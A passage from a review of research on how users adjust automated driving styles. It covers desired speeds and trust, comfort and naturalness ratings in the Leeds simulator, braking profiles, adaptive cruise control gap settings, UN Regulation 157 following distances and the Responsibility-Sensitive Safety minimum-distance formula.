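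The average following headway began at 1.6 seconds, reached 1.8 with the simple screen, and ended at 1.6. Participants changed this setting four or five times per ride, but the starting value may still have acted as an anchor, and a maker that chooses the default probably influences what its users later say they prefer. By the researchers' definition, eight of the 11 participants settled on their final values at least two minutes before the end of the ride.

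The setting in the last row of the table also affects people outside the car. If the user's car starts moving back 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h, the gap between them is initially less than half a second, though it grows as the faster car pulls away. The user spends slightly less time in the oncoming lane, but the other driver, who did not choose the setting, has a smaller margin. Trende and colleagues say that designers must make sure no set of values can create a critical situation. Limiting each slider separately may not achieve this, because two values that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

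### Stating a speed

Delmas and colleagues gave 103 participants written scenarios that combined three types of road with clear weather or heavy rain and light or dense traffic. For each scenario, participants stated how fast they would want the automated car to go and how fast they would drive themselves. The instructions ruled out speeding penalties in either case.

On the motorway, they wanted the car to drive at 114.4 km/h on average and said they would drive at 117.8 km/h themselves. The difference was similar on other roads and in the rain.

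| Road and weather | Own speed (km/h) | Speed wanted from the car (km/h) | Difference (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 128.5 | 125.2 | −3.2 |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 107.2 | 103.5 | −3.7 |
| Secondary road, clear | 82.7 | 80.1 | −2.6 |
| Secondary road, heavy rain | 75.3 | 72.4 | −3.0 |
| Town, clear | 48.7 | 45.7 | −3.0 |
| Town, heavy rain | 43.7 | 40.7 | −3.0 |

Rain reduced the speed people wanted on the motorway by about 21 km/h, whoever was driving. The reduction they wanted when the car drove itself was much smaller, about 3 km/h. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², a car going 125.2 km/h stops in about 4 m less than one going 128.5 km/h. In town, 3 km/h is a larger share of the speed, about 6% compared with 2.5% on a clear motorway.

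The difference of about 3 km/h was small but statistically significant in every situation. Delmas and colleagues had planned to treat any difference smaller than 2.97 km/h as equivalent, and this one was too close to that threshold for them to conclude that the two speeds were equivalent. They derived the threshold from their sample size, so it doesn't indicate what a passenger would notice.

The average hides a relationship with trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5 in a single question. The regression line is

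difference = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust,

where the difference is the speed wanted from the car minus the person's own speed, in km/h. At a trust of 1 it comes to −9.83 + 2.01 = −7.82, so the least trusting people want a car almost 8 km/h slower than themselves. At 5 it is −9.83 + 10.05 = +0.22, which is practically their own speed. The researchers had expected the most trusting people to want a car faster than themselves, and they did not find this.

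Trust accounted for about 15% of the variation, so it poorly predicts what any one person wants. Participants also rated their trust after answering all the scenarios, so their answers may have influenced their trust rather than the other way around. Someone who had just asked for a slow car two dozen times might well conclude that they don't trust it much.

One pleasant ride probably changes the desired speed very little. In Vasile and colleagues' experiment, trust rose from 3.47 to 3.64 on a different five-point scale, whether or not the car's style resembled the passenger's. If the two scales were comparable and trust caused the speed preference, that increase would raise the desired speed by about a third of a km/h.

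Participants answered in writing, without having to experience braking, a lorry alongside or a delay. They also gave both speeds for the same scenario, one after the other, which may have encouraged them to keep the numbers close. The survey is therefore better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size.

### Trust when the styles match

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, leaving out those in between. In a simulator without motion, half of each group rode in a car that drove aggressively and half in one that drove defensively, a comparison the motorway study could not make. The car could handle every situation by itself, but participants still had to watch the road and could take over at any time by pressing a button.

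| Measure | Aggressive driver, aggressive car | Aggressive driver, defensive car | Defensive driver, aggressive car | Defensive driver, defensive car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 6.13 |
| Comfort (0 to 8) | 6.50 | 5.75 | 4.00 | 6.63 |
| Feeling of safety (0 to 8) | 5.88 | 5.88 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
| Takeovers per person | 2.00 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Both groups trusted the matching car more and took over from it less often, but the mismatch mattered mainly to the defensive drivers, whose comfort was 2.6 points lower in the aggressive car. Aggressive drivers' comfort was less than a point lower in the defensive car. They felt equally safe in both cars, and the difference in their trust was not significant. If a maker could offer only one of these cars, the defensive one would be the better choice, because its average comfort across the two groups was 6.2, compared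 with 5.25 for the aggressive one.

Other evidence on trust supports this. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang surveyed 204 people and found that both careful and aggressive drivers trusted careful cars more, although aggressive drivers were more willing than careful ones to trust an aggressive car. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues found that trust is an important factor in which style people prefer and when they take over.

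With only eight people in each group, a few individuals can greatly change the takeover averages. The aggressive drivers in the defensive car took over 22 times. Two of them made 12 of those takeovers on open road, and one of the two made nine. Most people who took over on open road then drove faster than the car had, so impatience seems a better explanation than fear.

A takeover can itself be dangerous. In one scenario, a slow car ahead braked, and six people whose automated cars drove aggressively took over to slow down. Ma and Zhang measured the shortest time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and course. It averaged 2.05 seconds for the four defensive drivers and 0.41 seconds for the two aggressive ones, who came within about 1.5 m of the car in front. The automated car would have avoided a crash without their help. Six people are too few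 for a general rule, but if the pattern holds, matching a user's style would improve safety by discouraging takeovers.

The matching car averaged 52 mph where the limit was 45, and its time to collision with the slow car fell to 2.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the defensive car. The aggressive drivers felt no less safe in it, so their feeling of safety would be a bad basis for deciding how far a user may adjust a car. Ma and Zhang recommend moving the style only slightly towards the driver's own, within a safe range, and warn against building a very aggressive car to win aggressive drivers' trust.

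### Whether a driver can demonstrate a passenger's preference

The motorway demonstrations and the DLR adjustments both covered speed and following distance, so the limits of the style score cannot fully explain why their results differ. The DLR controller and its starting values may explain part of the difference. Timing probably matters too, because the Mercedes employees gave their demonstration before riding in the supposed Level 3 car and had to imagine what they would want from it, while the people in the simulator could try a setting, feel the result and change it again.

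Control also changes how a ride feels. A driver knows when the car will brake and can brake earlier if something looks wrong, while a passenger finds out when it happens. Horswill and McKenna's *The effect of perceived control on risk taking* describes a video experiment with 96 drivers, half of whom were told to imagine that they were driving and half that they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. Following distance, overtaking and gap acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups, so a lack of control may explain a wish for lower speed better than a wish for longer gaps.

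*The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (2020) studied how control affects perceived risk on real roads. Thirteen people drove a 180 km route and ten others rode as passengers, all rating the risk aloud at the same places. Another group rated it from video. The drivers gave the lowest ratings and the video watchers the highest, so simulators and surveys may make people seem more careful than they would be in a moving car.

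The Mercedes employees seem to have had some sense of this. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), they rated their own driving 2.62 but thought a passenger would rate it 2.90 (p = .009). Vasile and colleagues suggest that people know the same driving feels livelier to a passenger, and that a car should therefore drive more defensively than its owner to feel the same. Alternatively, the participants may have thought that others judge them less kindly than they judge themselves. If the researchers are right, either the participants did not apply this knowledge when they demonstrated what they wanted, or the score did not reflect it.

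Habit and traffic could have prevented drivers from showing the style they wanted. A driver who wants to show a longer gap has to hold it while other cars move into it, and has to suppress automatic reactions built up over years of practice. Many people may also misjudge how they currently drive, as Basu and colleagues' students did when they mistook other rides for their own. Passengers judging a finished ride don't have to deal with traffic or overcome habit, and they often choose a calmer style. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) found that people in a simulator preferred a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that they wanted a copy of their own.

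Drivers can probably demonstrate some preferences well, such as which lane to use, when to overtake and whether to keep to the speed limit. It is more difficult for them to demonstrate how hard the car should brake when they are passengers, because they are driving during the demonstration. An experiment could combine the methods by recording a person's demonstration, driving them along the same road in that style, and letting them adjust it from the passenger seat. If the ride began with the demonstrated values and the same controller drove throughout, any consistent change would show how people's preferences differ when they are not driving.

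## Comfort and naturalness in the Leeds driving simulator

A ride can resemble a person's own driving without being comfortable. Basu and colleagues asked their students about both resemblance and comfort in one interview. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) collected the two judgements separately in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*. Their 24 participants took the same automated rides on two days, about a week apart, and rated comfort on one day and naturalness on the other.

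The researchers defined a comfortable style as one "that does not cause any feeling of uneasiness or discomfort", and a natural style as the one "closest to your own driving". Even a machine could therefore score well on naturalness if it drove like the participant. The definition of comfort leaves out enjoyment, which was the main benefit of a faster ride for older people in Chemnitz, so a safe but dull ride could get the highest comfort rating.

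### Three styles on a winding road

The participants, 12 men and 12 women aged 20 to 49, sat in a Jaguar inside a dome that moves to imitate acceleration. The 15-minute route copied about 5 miles of real road in Bedfordshire, with winding rural stretches limited to 60 mph and villages limited to 40 mph. At 24 points, a beep prompted them to give a rating from −5 to +5.

Two of the three styles were recordings of human drivers. To choose them, the researchers sorted 14 people who had already driven the route into defensive, moderate and aggressive groups. They invited back four defensive drivers who scored low on a questionnaire about sensation seeking (roughly, an appetite for intense and risky experiences) and four aggressive drivers who scored high. From each set of four, they replayed the drive closest to the middle of its group.

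The third style came from a neural network trained on ten other people's driving. Its look-ahead was only one second, so it often changed speed. In the plots of the three drives, the aggressive driver was the fastest overall. The network slowed down and sped up in much the same places as the defensive driver, but less smoothly.

Peng and colleagues report the ratings as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.

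| Comparison | Odds ratio for comfort | Odds ratio for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive over machine-learned | 7.21 | 4.98 |
| Defensive over aggressive | 4.01 | 1.92 |
| Aggressive over machine-learned | 1.80 | 2.59 |

If the aggressive ride had a 50% chance of a high comfort rating, an odds ratio of 4.01 would give the defensive ride a chance of about 80%. Under the same assumption for naturalness, the odds ratio of 1.92 would give it about 66%. The aggressive style was therefore much further below the defensive style in comfort than in naturalness. The difference is even clearer in the ratings people gave at the end of each ride, where they found the aggressive style more natural than the network's (p < .01) but not significantly more comfortable (p = .49).

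On rural roads, the defensive style outscored the network by more as the bends became tighter, but the gap disappeared in the tightest bends, with a radius under 150 m, perhaps because every driver has to slow down for those. In the villages, the defensive style was still the favourite, while the aggressive style and the network scored about the same. Peng and colleagues suggest that bends matter less at village speeds.

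The comparison between the two human drivers is more useful than the one between humans and the machine. The researchers trained the network on little data and hand-tuned the software that carried out its plans, so its poor ratings are weak evidence about today's machine-learned driving. But the human comparison depends on two people. If the aggressive driver took one bend unusually fast, all 24 participants felt it, and the study had no style in between for anyone who wanted a little more pace.

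### Sensation seeking and personality

After the last ride, the participants filled in the same sensation-seeking questionnaire, which has 20 items and a maximum score of 80. The researchers split them into 13 lower scorers, who averaged 48.5, and 11 higher scorers, who averaged 59.5. The aggressive driver in the recording had scored 59 and the defensive one 43.

Both groups found the defensive style the most comfortable. The lower scorers also rated it much more natural than the other two styles, while the higher scorers rated the defensive and aggressive styles about equally natural. The higher scorers seem to have recognised something of their own driving in the aggressive style, even though they found it less comfortable than the defensive one.

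These results are an argument against giving thrill-seeking customers a sporty driving style by default, although 11 people are too few to settle the matter and some of them may have enjoyed a ride they rated as less comfortable. A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Comfort in automated driving* (2018, not the 2024 review of the same name), Bellem, Thiel and colleagues had 72 people rate automated manoeuvres in a simulator. They found that personality had no influence on which versions people preferred, and that self-reported driving style had only a marginal effect. Bellem adds in her doctoral thesis (2017) that some personality types seemed less particular about the style they got.

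Beggiato and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, found that differences in how much discomfort people feel were fairly stable over a year, and that initial trust was the most important personal factor. They recommend driving-style profiles that users can select, or a car that adapts to discomfort as it occurs. If discomfort is that stable, a saved setting should remain suitable for a long time, but the user would have to choose it because a personality test would not reveal which setting suits them.

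### Which movements predicted the ratings

A "defensive" driving style combines several speeds, forces and distances, and a carmaker needs to know which of them matter. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the same 24 people's earlier ratings with the car's measured movements. For each section of road, they took the highest value of each of eight quantities and estimated how each was related to the ratings when the other seven stayed the same.

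Yaw is the car's rotation about a vertical axis, yaw rate is how fast it rotates, and yaw acceleration is how fast that rate changes. Lateral offset is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The figures below show the change in rating, on the scale from −5 to +5, when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

| Peak value in the section | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 | −0.81 |
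| Yaw acceleration | −0.57 | −0.47 |
| Yaw rate | +0.37 | +0.40 |
| Forward or backward jerk | +0.34 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Yaw | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Forward or backward acceleration | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Speed | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Lateral offset | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

Sideways acceleration had the largest effect on both comfort and naturalness ratings. Yaw acceleration came next, and it probably reflects abrupt steering in general. The researchers left sideways jerk out of the model because it was so closely correlated with yaw acceleration (.92), so we cannot tell from the data whether people disliked the jerk or the yaw acceleration.

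The positive figure for yaw rate looks odd, since few passengers would ask for a car that turns faster, but it may reflect a preference for lower speed. Sideways acceleration is speed multiplied by yaw rate, so if sideways acceleration stays the same, a higher yaw rate means a slower car in a tighter bend. At 2 m/s², for example, a car turns at 0.13 radians per second at 54 km/h and at 0.20 at 36 km/h. The model also includes speed, but only the peak for each section, which the car may have reached before the bend.

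Peng and colleagues attribute the positive effect of yaw to a liking for corner cutting, which most people do when they drive themselves. But in the literature review of their 2026 interview study, they describe a simulator experiment whose participants were more comfortable when the car cut corners less and reacted more visibly to oncoming traffic.

Another surprise is that more forward and backward jerk went with higher comfort. The Leeds researchers give the same explanation that de Winkel and colleagues gave for their short pushes, which is that a strong jerk usually lasts only a moment. The route also had no sudden braking, so its jerks and forward forces may all have stayed within a range that people hardly minded. That would explain why forward and backward acceleration had no significant effect here, though other experiments have found one.

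Lane position hardly differed between the three styles, so the results for lateral offset are not evidence that distance is irrelevant to comfort. There was also no traffic for the car to interact with, so the researchers could not test whether a short gap to the car ahead made people uneasy.

### How far to trust the figures

The 24 people gave roughly 1,650 comfort ratings, but these cover only 69 different stretches of driving. Each of the three styles was used on 23 road sections, after the researchers excluded a roundabout. Everyone who rode through a given bend in the aggressive style felt exactly the same movement. The model allowed for differences between people and between styles, but not for other things, such as a row of parked cars, that made a stretch pleasant or unpleasant for everybody.

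The correction used earlier for Basu and colleagues' students shows roughly how much this could matter. If the 24 ratings of a stretch have a leftover correlation of only 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 23 × 0.1 = 3.3, and the standard errors by about 1.8. The effect of sideways acceleration on comfort would then be 5.7 standard errors from zero instead of about 10, which is still strong evidence. Jerk would fall from 3.8 standard errors to 2.1 and yaw from 3.2 to 1.7, so we couldn't be confident in either effect.

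The eight quantities together explained 11% of the variation in comfort. Adding the person and the style to the model raised this to 47%. Some people gave higher ratings throughout, and the three styles differed in ways that the peak values did not capture. A peak does not show, for example, how often the network changed its speed.

### What similarity added

The participants also drove the route themselves, half of them before the automated rides and half afterwards. Peng and colleagues could therefore measure how much each automated ride differed from a person's own driving, instead of relying on the person's impression. To calculate the distance between the two drives, they took the differences at the same points along the road, squared them, added them up and took the square root. If a person drives at 53, 49 and 40 mph at three points and the car at 50, 45 and 40, the distance is √(9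 + 16 + 0) = 5.

| Larger difference from own driving in | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| Yaw | −0.46 | −0.37 |
| Forward or backward jerk | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Lateral offset | −0.14 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Sideways acceleration | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Sideways jerk | +0.56 | +0.40 |

A negative figure means that people gave lower ratings when the car drove less like them. Speed had the largest effect on naturalness, so it seems to be the main thing that makes a car feel like one's own driving. (The paper's abstract also credits similarity in lateral offset, but the effect was not significant for either rating.)

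Because the measure squares differences, a car that drives 5 mph slower than its passenger would scores the same as one that drives 5 mph faster. The result therefore does not show that people want a car to drive at their own speed. They may prefer a slightly slower car, as did Delmas and colleagues' participants, who asked for 3 km/h less.

People were, however, more comfortable when the car's sideways jerk differed from their own, and Peng (2024), in *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, warns that copying it may make a ride worse. One likely reason is that people make many small steering corrections, especially in a simulator, and do not enjoy having them replayed. A system that learns from its owner would probably do better to copy the owner's speed but not the corrections.

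Similarity explained only 4% of the variation in comfort, compared with 11% for the car's own movements. Each explained 10% of the variation in naturalness. The comparison is rough, because the similarity model also allowed for differences between types of road, which may have accounted for some of the effect. The researchers also did not put both sets of measurements into one model, so it is unclear how much similarity adds once the car drives smoothly. These figures suggest that a carmaker that wants comfortable passengers should reduce the sideways forces before working on imitation.

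### Lane changes, acceleration and braking

Peak values don't show how a manoeuvre unfolds, which Bellem studied in three steps for her thesis. First, 24 people drove in different styles on motorways or on urban and rural roads. The useful measures included acceleration and jerk in both directions and the time gap to the car ahead, but their values depended on the manoeuvre. She then had 72 people rate combinations of these measures, on a test track or in a moving simulator. Acceleration was a key influence on comfort, though not the only one.

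The 2018 experiment varied how acceleration builds up and fades within a manoeuvre. For speeding up, Bellem and colleagues recommend keeping acceleration and jerk as small as possible. For a lane change, they also recommend small accelerations, but with early feedback so that passengers immediately feel the car begin to move over. If it starts too gently, passengers may wonder what the car is doing.

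People liked human-like braking less than either of two artificial alternatives, one in which the braking force built up and faded symmetrically and one in which it faded more slowly. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) report in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* that the human-like version began with a rapid jerk that lasted two seconds.

Horn and colleagues tested three braking profiles with 36 people in a real automated car on a closed track. In one, deceleration rose smoothly to 1.0 m/s², with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³. The other two imitated a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, coasted for about two seconds and then braked. In these, deceleration held at 0.5 m/s² during the coasting phase and then rose to 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². All three profiles received average comfort ratings above 6 out of 7, and the differences between them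 were not significant (p = .053).

The ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for differences, so the rankings were more informative. People ranked the gentler chauffeur profile first significantly more often than the stronger one, which some called sporty or jerky, but not significantly more often than the simple profile. The chauffeur's success also qualifies Bellem's result, because passengers may like how a trained chauffeur brakes even if they dislike how ordinary drivers do.

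In earlier studies that Horn and colleagues review, people liked peak braking between 0.5 and 1.3 m/s². Those studies and Horn and colleagues' own results suggest that a braking setting could run from about 0.5 to 1.5 m/s² without making most passengers uncomfortable. In another experiment, which Peng and colleagues describe in their 2026 review, people accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly.

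### Which quantities could become settings

Sideways acceleration is the best candidate. It had the strongest effect in Leeds, people with different personalities at least roughly agreed about it, and a lower limit normally makes the car safer. In a given bend, sideways acceleration and braking distance both grow with the square of the speed, so reducing one by a fifth also reduces the other by a fifth. In a bend with a 100 m radius, lowering the limit from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s² slows the car from 57 to 51 km/h. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², it then stops in 12.5 m instead of 15.6 m.

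This only works if the car meets the limit by slowing down. It could instead cut the corner, which makes its path less curved and lowers the sideways force at the same speed. The passenger would feel the same improvement, but the car would pass closer to the edge of the road or to oncoming traffic. A comfort setting for bends therefore also needs a fixed safety constraint on lane position.

Smoother steering is also suitable as a user setting, because it changes how ordinary driving feels and barely reduces the safety margin as long as the car is still allowed to swerve in an emergency. It is less clear whether users should be able to adjust forward and backward jerk. Bellem recommends keeping it low when the car speeds up, but the Leeds riders did not seem to mind it, and small adjustments would probably do no harm. Speed mattered in Leeds mainly when it came to how closely it matched the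 rider's own. A user could choose a lower speed, but a preference for a familiar speed does not justify letting the car exceed the limits set by law and visibility.

A maker could combine several of these limits in one menu. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use driver profiles that limit forward and sideways acceleration and jerk. The limits for public transport fall within those for normal driving, which fall within those for aggressive driving. They apply to the car's actual movement, which is what a passenger feels, rather than to its software's commands. On a road like the one in Leeds, the sideways limits would probably account for most of the difference in comfort.

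Gentle braking needs more care, because its effect on safety depends on what the car is braking for. Before a stop sign, a gentler car only needs more road. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 62 m at a steady 1.0 m/s² and 41 m at 1.5 m/s². If the car has misjudged the distance, it can still brake harder. When it is following another car, it cannot choose when to start braking. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the one in front brakes at 2 m/s², the front car stops in 48 m. A following car that starts braking at the same moment, but at only 1 m/s², needs 96 m. To brake that gently without a collision, it would have to be about 3.5 seconds behind when the braking starts. A user who asks for both soft braking and a short gap therefore cannot have both when traffic slows down.

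## Following distance: the cruise-control button, UN Regulation 157 and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers already adjust one part of an automated driving style with a button on the steering wheel. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets, slows down behind a slower car and keeps a time gap to it. The button switches between a few fixed gaps. The gap affects safety as well as comfort, so any system that offers a choice needs a minimum, and somebody has to set it.

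### The gap button

Most ACC systems keep the time gap constant, so the distance in metres grows in proportion to speed. According to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), this gives the car the same time to react at any speed. The paper gives the range of gaps in ISO 15622, the international standard for ACC, as 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Human drivers keep 1 to 2 seconds, and the German motoring club ADAC recommends 1.8. At 130 km/h, the standard's minimum is 29 m and ADAC's recommendation is 65 m. The current edition of the standard is ISO (2018), and ISO has a fourth edition in draft.

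At a gap of 0.8 seconds, a system that responds in half a second would stop in time if its car and the one ahead brake equally hard from the same speed. A driver who first has to notice that the system has *not* braked would probably brake too late.

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2011) reports which following gaps eight men and eight women in the San Francisco Bay Area chose when they commuted in a borrowed Infiniti SUV. The car's adaptive cruise control offered gaps of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds and reset to the longest each time the driver switched it on, so a shorter gap was always a deliberate choice. The average setting was 1.54 seconds. Men chose significantly shorter gaps than women, and most of the men used the shortest gap most of the time.

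The same people then tried a cooperative version, in which the car ahead transmitted its movements by radio. It offered gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The average setting fell to 0.71 seconds, and the men kept the system at 0.6 seconds more than 81% of the time. Many of them had chosen the shortest gap in both versions, which was 1.1 seconds in the first. For drivers like these, the shortest available gap determines the following distance. At 108 km/h, the difference between 1.1 and 0.6 seconds is 15 m.

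The comparison is not quite fair to the drivers. The radio link let the car respond sooner, which may have made a short gap feel safe, and a researcher rode in the cooperative car. Drivers also couldn't choose a gap longer than 1.1 seconds. The women used that setting about 22% of the time, so some of them may have wanted a longer gap than the menu offered.

Comfort also influenced the choice of gap. Several of the first participants complained that the cooperative system kept speeding up and backing off at the 0.6-second gap, and one woman said she preferred longer gaps only because the ride was smoother. Nowakowski and colleagues made the controller gentler for the last eight participants, but this did not significantly change the gaps people chose. With eight people in each group, only a large effect would have been statistically significant.

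One well-chosen gap may satisfy most people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) describes an experiment in which 24 people drove at nine speeds from 25 to 65 mph and rated the gap that an existing ACC system kept. Nearly 80% were consistently comfortable with it, with a low of 56% at 45 mph.

### Speeding with the system on

ACC drivers also set their own speed, which a limit on the gap does not restrict. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports on 40 people from the Boston area who each drove a Range Rover or a Volvo for about four weeks. On motorways, they were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit when using ACC, alone or combined with lane centring, than when driving manually. *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*,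 which describes the same experiment, reports that the probability of speeding rose from 77% in manual driving to 95% with ACC. When drivers sped, they exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph without ACC and 7.0 mph with it.

IIHS estimates from a common formula that an extra 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The researchers did not study actual crashes or account for ACC's other effects, including its effect on following distance. Other studies have found that ACC at its default setting keeps longer gaps than most human drivers, and insurance claims suggest that ACC may reduce crashes overall.

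A longer gap could compensate for a slightly higher speed in some situations. By a rough calculation, an extra 0.9 mph at 72 mph lengthens the braking distance on a dry road by about 1.6 m, while moving from a 1.1-second gap to a 1.6-second gap adds 16 m of following distance. The longer gap therefore matters far more in a chain of braking cars. It doesn't help when the car comes upon a stationary obstacle in an empty lane, and the higher speed then makes the impact worse.

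The system may not have caused the speeding, because drivers chose when to switch it on, and some may have done so where they meant to drive fast anyway. The controls may also have contributed, since both cars let drivers raise the set speed in 5 mph steps, which makes it easy to round up. IIHS suggests that carmakers could cap the speed or link it to the posted limit, but warns that risky drivers might then stop using ACC and lose its benefits.

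### The distance table in UN Regulation 157

At Level 3, the user may look away from the road, so the minimum gap cannot depend on a driver's vigilance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for type approval of "automated lane keeping systems", which drive by themselves on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, while the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and also covers lane changes.

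Up to 60 km/h, the regulation prescribes a minimum time gap that grows with speed.

| Speed (km/h) | Minimum gap, cars and vans | Distance | Minimum gap, buses and lorries | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 1.2 s | 2.4 m |
| 10 | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
| 20 | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 1.6 s | 8.9 m |
| 30 | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 1.8 s | 15.0 m |
| 40 | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 2.0 s | 22.2 m |
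| 50 | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 2.2 s | 30.6 m |
| 60 | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 2.4 s | 40.0 m |

For speeds between the rows, the system interpolates, so a car travelling at 45 km/h needs 1.45 seconds, or about 18 m.

At 60 km/h, a Level 3 car must stay at least 26.7 m behind the car ahead, while the 0.8-second minimum for ACC would allow 13.3 m. The minimum for ACC is shorter, even though a person supervising it reacts more slowly than a computer, because the United Nations leaves responsibility with the driver for assistance systems, such as those under UN Regulation 171.

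The table stops at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system must keep the minimum distance set by national traffic rules. In February 2021, the Korean expert in the UN working party that was extending the regulation to higher speeds noted that traffic rules governed the time gap, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. A Level 3 car on a motorway may therefore need a different minimum after crossing a border. Where national law requires only a "sufficient" distance, the manufacturer has to choose a numerical minimum.

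At every speed, the system must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can. The gap in the table is long enough for this on a dry road. Suppose both cars are travelling at 60 km/h and the one ahead brakes at 10 m/s², stopping in 13.9 m. If the automated car starts braking half a second later, it covers 8.3 m before it slows down and another 27.8 m while braking at 5 m/s². That braking rate is the threshold in the regulation's definition of an imminent collision risk. The automated car therefore needs a gap of 22.2 m, and the table gives 26.7 m. It would need a longer gap on a wet road, and the regulation requires the system to adapt its speed to such conditions.

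The regulation sets only a minimum following distance, so a manufacturer can still offer customers a choice of distances at or above it. A user who finds the minimum too long cannot set a shorter one.

### When another car cuts in

Other drivers can break the minimum at any moment by pulling into the gap. The regulation deals first with the danger of an immediate collision. The system must avoid a crash with a slower car that cuts in, provided that the time to collision is longer than

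v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The formula describes a car that needs 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it is no faster than the one ahead. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other 40, the difference is 5.6 m/s and the result is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 m. The system must therefore cope with a car that pulls in only 5 m ahead. Two further conditions apply. The other car has to hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking.

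Once the danger has passed, the gap may still be much too short, and the system has to restore it at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless an emergency requires it. If a car has cut in 10 m ahead and is now also travelling at 60 km/h, the gap is 16.7 m too short. Driving 5 km/h slower than the car ahead, the automated car restores the gap in about 12 seconds.

A rule that demanded the full distance at every instant would be worse, because the car would brake hard whenever someone changed lanes in front of it, and drivers behind would have to do the same. The regulation specifically requires manufacturers to address this kind of disturbance, in which each car brakes a little harder than the one ahead. The safety constraint therefore has to govern how the car responds to a short gap, because the car alone cannot always prevent one.

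The regulation also protects drivers when the automated car moves in front of them. It may start to enter a lane only if any car behind it there that is travelling no faster than it is at least one second away, which is 22 m at 80 km/h. Trende and colleagues' participants chose an average gap of 15 m on simulated rural roads, which a Level 3 system would not be allowed to use on a motorway.

### Deriving a minimum distance

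The UN table gives distances without showing the braking assumptions that would justify them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, started instead from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They tried to turn this duty into formulas that engineers can check, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

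No car can avoid every crash. On a motorway, a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aimed for a car that never *causes* a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They also wanted it to drive assertively enough to keep traffic moving.

For following another car, they consider the worst case that they think a careful driver should allow for:

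1. The car ahead, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for. It stops after v_f²/(2·b_max).
2. The car behind, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
3. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking it is sure to achieve, and stops after another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min).

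The car behind must not travel further than the car ahead plus the distance between them. The minimum distance is therefore

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative.

If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the car behind covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m during the response time and speeds up to 31 m/s. It needs another 961/12 = 80.1 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 900/16 = 56.3 m. The minimum distance is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 m, a time gap of 1.3 seconds. This safety constraint would rule out a 1-second setting (30 m) and allow a 1.5-second setting (45 m).

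Unlike a time gap, the formula also depends on the speed of the car ahead. If that car is travelling at only 20 m/s, it stops in 25 m and the minimum distance rises to 70 m, although the time gap at any given distance is unchanged.

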